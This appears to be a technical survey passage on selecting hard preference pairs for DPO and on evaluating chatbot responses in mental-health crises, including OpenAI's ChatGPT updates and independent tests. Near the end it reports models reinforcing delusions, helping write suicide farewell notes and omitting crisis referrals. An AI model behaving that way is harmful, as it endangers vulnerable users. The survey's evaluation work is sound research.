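Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth every time, but only by about a point, and the standard error of a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts is about 1.4 points. Training on a random tenth also did nearly as well as training on the full data, or better. These results are good evidence that a small subset can be enough, but much weaker evidence that it should consist of hard pairs.

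Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the hard pairs but train on them differently. They call a pair hard if a judge model gave its two responses similar ratings. Their method, MixDPO, trains on the other pairs with DPO and then has the model imitate the chosen responses from the hard ones. DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar, whereas imitation directly raises the probability of the chosen one.

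On UltraFeedback, the method classified 7,387 pairs as hard. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Measure | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |

MixDPO was clearly best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more challenging prompts. In a direct comparison, imitating the hard pairs gave a better length-controlled win rate than stopping training after the easy ones.

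The method is sensitive to the choice of pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff so that half of the data went to imitation, the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, below the starting model's 10.2%. When they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next tenth, MixDPO did no better than Selective DPO.

Another option is to keep the prompt and discard the pair. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, sampled two responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They used pairs with a large score gap for DPO and saved the other prompts for a later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote new responses. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, average reward was 1.50 after DPO, 2.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.80 with this combination. These scores may be inflated because they came from the same reward model that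 guided training. The reward model was also least accurate on pairs with small score gaps, which made up more than half of that data.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "hard":

| Study | What counts as hard | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under copies of the same model | Dropped |
| *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* | Low average reward for the prompt | Dropped |
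| Liu and colleagues (FocalPO) | Low probability of the labeled ranking | Slightly less weight |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin under another model | Kept, with the rest dropped |
| Pang and colleagues | Similar ratings from a judge | Imitation instead of DPO |
| Gou and Nguyen | Similar scores from a reward model | Reinforcement learning on the prompt |

Suppose a judge rates two responses to an overdose prompt 5 and 2, but the model strongly prefers the worse one. The pair is hard by Selective DPO's measure and easy by MixDPO's. Two equally good birthday messages are hard by MixDPO's measure, but a model that gives them equal rewards has a loss of 0.69, which may put the pair in the middle of Selective DPO's ranking.

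More than half of MixDPO's hard pairs were exact ties. For another test, Pang and colleagues drew 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had the same rating, and every such pair falls below their cutoff. When two responses tie, the label is arbitrary, so a model learns nothing useful from comparing them, but it can still benefit from imitating an acceptable response. MixDPO's success is therefore consistent with the finding that DPO on hard pairs can do harm.

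The disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to explain. Ranking by highest DPO loss and ranking by smallest margin give the same order if the same model does the scoring. The two teams used different scoring models, but both found that rankings were fairly consistent across models. Qi and colleagues include a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as based on large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Selective DPO. Training one model on equally large sets of the easiest, middle and hardest pairs from one dataset, ranked by one score, would settle the question, but neither paper reports that experiment.

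Data quality could explain part of the difference. Difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on the cleaner dataset. Model strength could also explain part of it, since larger or better-trained models tolerated more difficult data. The largest model trained in these studies had 14 billion parameters, so the best share to keep for a current frontier model could be much higher than 81%.

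Win rates from different papers can't be compared. Before any preference training, Tulu-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% in Qi and colleagues' tests and 18.1% in the self-play study. When Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO with a newer judge, it beat DPO by 13.7 points on raw win rate but was half a point behind after the correction for length. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won only 1.1% of comparisons, against 20.3% for DPO. A score that low may mean the training run failed, but it is still a reason to test the method's settings before using them on a new model.

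### What chat scores leave out

None of these studies measured how a model behaves on rare, dangerous prompts. AlpacaEval 2 is a general test with 805 prompts, too few to cover them reliably, so a higher win rate on it cannot show that dropping hard pairs is safe for rare, dangerous prompts.

Only Qi and colleagues, who also trained reward models on their selected pairs, report a separate safety score. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs instead of all the data raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety category by 1.4 to 4.3 points. This slightly favors keeping hard pairs, but the score measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, not what a chat model writes. On one of the four datasets, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

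Average chat quality can hide losses in mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on grade-school problems after DPO on all of UltraFeedback but 14.5% after Selective DPO on the easiest half, even though its chat win rate had more than doubled. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to removing difficult mathematics examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. They could correct the problem because they had a mathematics test, but a similar loss on prompts about overdoses would go unnoticed without a test for those prompts.

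A high held-out loss can also reflect rarity rather than difficulty. If a dataset contains 50 overdose pairs, each copy of the model trains on only about 25 of them before scoring the rest. Some of those pairs may have a high loss only because the copy trained on so few similar ones, and dropping them would leave even fewer overdose pairs in the dataset.

Filters designed for safety data can have a similar effect. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) drops pairs in which the two responses are almost equally safe or the chosen one is not safe enough, because such pairs teach the model little or mislead it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes comparable rules. A judge scores safety in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a pair stays only if its better response scores above 3 and the gap is at least 1. The minimum gap removes only ties, which is reasonable, but the minimum score removes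 every prompt for which the model failed to produce a good response, and those may be the prompts that most need attention. It would be better to discard the pair but keep the prompt and obtain a good response to it.

### A procedure for high-stakes pairs

Suppose a developer has 40,000 preference pairs, 200 of them about overdoses. Ranking by held-out loss puts 150 of the 200 in the hardest half. Dropping that half might improve average chat quality, but it would leave only 50 overdose pairs. So the developer exempts all 200 from automatic filtering and examines the 150 hard ones separately.

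The developer first audits the labels. Two emergency physicians independently compare the responses in each pair without seeing the original label, and they can mark a pair as equal. Both agree with the original label on 100 pairs, prefer the other response on 22, and call 10 equal. They disagree with each other on the remaining 18. The developer reverses the 22 wrong labels. Reversing all 150 would also have made the 100 correct labels wrong.

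Next, the developer looks at why the experts disagree. The experts settle 8 of the 18 pairs through discussion, mostly after noticing that a response did not account for the person's age or the time since the overdose. The other 10 reflect real differences of opinion, so the developer removes them from the comparisons, along with the 10 equal pairs. That leaves 130 pairs with a clear answer.

The third step is to test a larger model. The developer trains the current model and a larger one on part of the corrected data and tests them on the rest, then repeats this with different splits until each of the 130 pairs has been held out for testing. The current model ranks 70 pairs correctly, little better than chance, while the larger one ranks 112 correctly. The labels are therefore learnable, and the current model's limits are probably part of the problem. If both had done badly, the developer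 would look for missing information in the prompts or collect more varied examples. Using the larger model for these conversations might be the best solution, but if it is too slow or expensive, the developer needs another way to teach the smaller one.

A demonstration may work where a comparison doesn't, but its source matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources of chosen responses for safety pairs. Training on refusals written by people, which were very unlike the model's own writing, made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself, following an added instruction, did not have these effects. The experiment used DPO rather than imitation and tested refusals rather than helpful answers, but it suggests having the model draft each answer from the physicians' instructions and a physician correct it.

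The developer then trains three versions of the model that differ only in how they use the 150 hard pairs, and physicians judge their responses to 300 new overdose prompts:

| Use of the 150 hard pairs | Failures on 300 new prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 42 | 14% |
| 130 corrected comparisons, trained with DPO | 33 | 11% |
| 150 demonstrations, trained by imitation | 18 | 6% |

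Demonstrations beat dropping the pairs by 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. They beat corrected comparisons by 5 points, with a margin of about 4.5, so those two runs are worth repeating with new random seeds. The developer also checks how often the model refuses harmless questions about medicines, because imitating the demonstrations could make it treat every mention of pills as an emergency. If refusals stay level, the demonstrations are still the better choice even with a one-point drop in the average win rate.

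The other 19,850 pairs in the hardest half can go through a quicker process. For birthday messages and other low-stakes requests, the developer can drop pairs based on held-out loss and choose the cutoff on a development set. Any other group where a bad answer could seriously hurt someone needs its own audit before the developer removes any of its pairs.

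## A deployed example: ChatGPT and mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company looked for rare failures, tried to fix them and checked the results. It explains the measurements in far more detail than the training, so other developers can learn more about testing than about choosing a fix.

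### Rare conversations and false alarms

OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of conversation occur:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

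These small percentages represent a lot of people. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 users a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Finding these conversations automatically produces many false alarms. The share of flagged messages that are real cases, called precision, is

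$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of messages that are real cases, $r$ is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector screens 10 million messages, of which 1,000 (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, it produces 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only 8% of the flags are real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000.

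Errors like these also affect the prevalence estimates. In the example, counting flags would put the rate at 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who only hint at what is wrong.

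Having people review every flagged conversation is not practical. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group searching millions of messages could not keep up with the disturbing content.

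### What OpenAI disclosed about the repair

OpenAI lists five steps, which resemble the mining loop in the previous section but start with definitions:

1. Define the possible harms.
2. Measure them with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model further and change the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat where needed.

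The definitions were detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and should not respond. More than 170 clinicians helped with the research. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, and others rated or analyzed responses from different models.

OpenAI used the guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. This keeps training and testing consistent, but a mistake in a guide could go unnoticed, because a model that learned the mistake would score well.

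OpenAI disclosed very little about the training. It said it "post-trained" the model, meaning it trained the model further after its initial training on general text. It didn't say how many examples it used, whether they included the clinicians' responses, or whether it used preference pairs. It also didn't say whether it gave rare conversations extra weight, sampled them more often, or used group DRO or a separate limit on harm, so the results can't count as evidence for or against any of these methods.

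OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. Some of the improvement in real use may have come from these product changes.

### Three kinds of evidence

The table shows OpenAI's results for the updated model. Each column uses a different kind of evidence. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

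| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired responses in real use | Fewer undesired responses, by clinicians' ratings | Acceptable responses in difficult automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The estimates from real use are the most direct evidence of what happened to users, but OpenAI reported only relative reductions. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The estimates also depend on finding the relevant conversations. If the detector and the model both miss an indirect sign of suicidal thinking, the estimates won't include the bad response that follows. For self-harm, OpenAI says the reduction came as it introduced both the new model and additional safeguards, so the improvement can't all be attributed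 to training.

The ratings of about 1,800 responses in difficult conversations are the most independent of the three, because clinicians made them. The clinicians compared the October update with GPT-4o, though, so their ratings don't show how much the update improved on the August model.

The automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, show the largest gains. In the first row, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, compared with a 65% reduction in real use. OpenAI cautions that these error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses.

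### Tests made from an older model's failures

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) Such tests help find remaining weaknesses, but they can exaggerate how much a new model has improved.

As with mined prompts, fresh responses from the old model would correct for failures that were just bad luck. They don't solve a second problem, which is that two models can have different weaknesses. Suppose an old model and a new one each consistently fail on 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and only 300 of those failures are the same:

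| Test | Old model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 conversations | 90% | 90% |
| The 1,000 that the old model failed | 0% | 70% |
| The 1,000 that the new model failed | 70% | 0% |

The models are equally good overall, but a test made from the old model's failures shows a 70-point gain. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of relevant conversations, or difficult ones chosen without looking at either model's responses.

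OpenAI's results fit this concern. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new in October, and OpenAI ran them on the August model retrospectively. Failures on these tests fell by 90% and 95%, while failures on two older self-harm tests in the same system card fell by a little under half. This difference doesn't prove exaggeration, because OpenAI had already worked on self-harm and the new training may have helped more in the other areas.

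The next release gave clearer evidence that these tests can be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad responses from past models. The tests therefore measure how well a new model recovers from mistakes that it might not have made.

On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3%, down from 94.4% for the October model, but early measurements with real users suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on emotional reliance fell from 81.2% to 78.5%, while measurements with real users showed an improvement with high confidence.

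The tests also changed between reports. The same August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in October's system card and 68.8% in November's, so scores from different cards don't form a single trend.

### When clinicians disagree

When two clinicians rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so experts still disagree even when the stakes are high. InstructGPT's labelers agreed at a similar rate, 73%, although they were comparing ordinary responses.

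Some agreement also happens by chance. If two clinicians each approved a random 70% of responses, they would still agree 58% of the time.

If every response has one correct rating and clinicians make errors independently, each with probability $e$, then two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Under these assumptions, agreement of 71% to 77% implies that a single clinician's label is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Using the majority label from three clinicians would reduce this to between 5% and 8%.

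The assumption is too simple, because some of the disagreement probably reflects different clinical views. One psychiatrist may want the model to challenge a delusion gently, while another may want it to focus on the person's fear. A majority vote would hide that difference without showing that the minority was wrong.

One clinician's rating is therefore not enough to settle a difficult case, and disputed labels need an audit like the one for overdose pairs before any method gives high-loss examples extra weight. The automated score of 92% measures agreement with OpenAI's guides, which some clinicians would apply differently.

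### Later models and signs spread across conversations

A message can look harmless until it is read alongside earlier ones. For example, a question about the dose of a medicine means something different if the user talked the day before about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an attempt to address this, in which a separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

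OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spread the warning signs across several conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

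The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses generated with the summaries and those generated without them. A harder test would use harmless questions from people who had earlier mentioned distress, because a summary is most likely to make the model too cautious with these users.

OpenAI also began testing models with simulated users who react to what the model writes. The table shows the share of the models' messages that complied with its safety policies, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July:

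| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Progress was uneven. On self-harm, 14.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the policies, about six times the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI added cases that GPT-5.5 handled badly, that could explain some of GPT-5.5's low scores, but not why the newer Sol did no better on self-harm. Sol outscored GPT-5.5, 94.5% to 91.7%, on a standard self-harm test that judges only the final response. A developer who ran only that test would have missed the weakness in longer exchanges.

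OpenAI also replayed real conversations with Sol, using the method of Williams and colleagues, and predicted that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of all responses. Both figures are higher than the 0.01% of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025. The new category may be broader, or many of the flags may be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels can be imprecise for rare behaviors.

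OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than Sol on all three simulated-user tests and in conversations where no single message revealed the user's intent, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI says it taught the model to respond to signs of mental health problems as part of training on a large and varied set of examples, but again does not say how it weighted them.

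The same month, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The test also covers everyday stress and relationship problems, because most earlier tests focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, includes both MentalHealthBench and the simulated-user tests.

### Independent tests

In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published a much larger comparison. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies, and used automated judges to look for 14 behaviors. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check these behaviors.

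Newer models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports OpenAI's claim of real progress, although the highest rates among the newest models were still worrying. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure how often real users encounter such responses.

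The remaining problems often appeared when a model treated a crisis as an ordinary task. Some models still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes to loved ones. These requests look like the common, harmless ones that models have learned to fulfill.

Transluce received data and special access from some of the companies it evaluated, under legal agreements. It published the agreement template and the conversations, which lets others check its work.

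Tests from October were less encouraging. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, described a failure in the product around the model, which better responses would not fix.

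Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, examined whether models refer people in crisis to sources of help, such as a suicide hotline. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized the distress but failed to refer the user in 35% of test conversations. (The headline misstates this as 35% of chatbots.) The problem was worst in longer conversations, where models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral.

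This result can be consistent with OpenAI's high scores, because OpenAI's main safety metric checks whether a response contains disallowed content. A kind reply that never mentions a hotline may pass this check and still leave someone without the help they need. A test for emergencies should therefore also list what a good response has to include, and fail any response that omits any of it.
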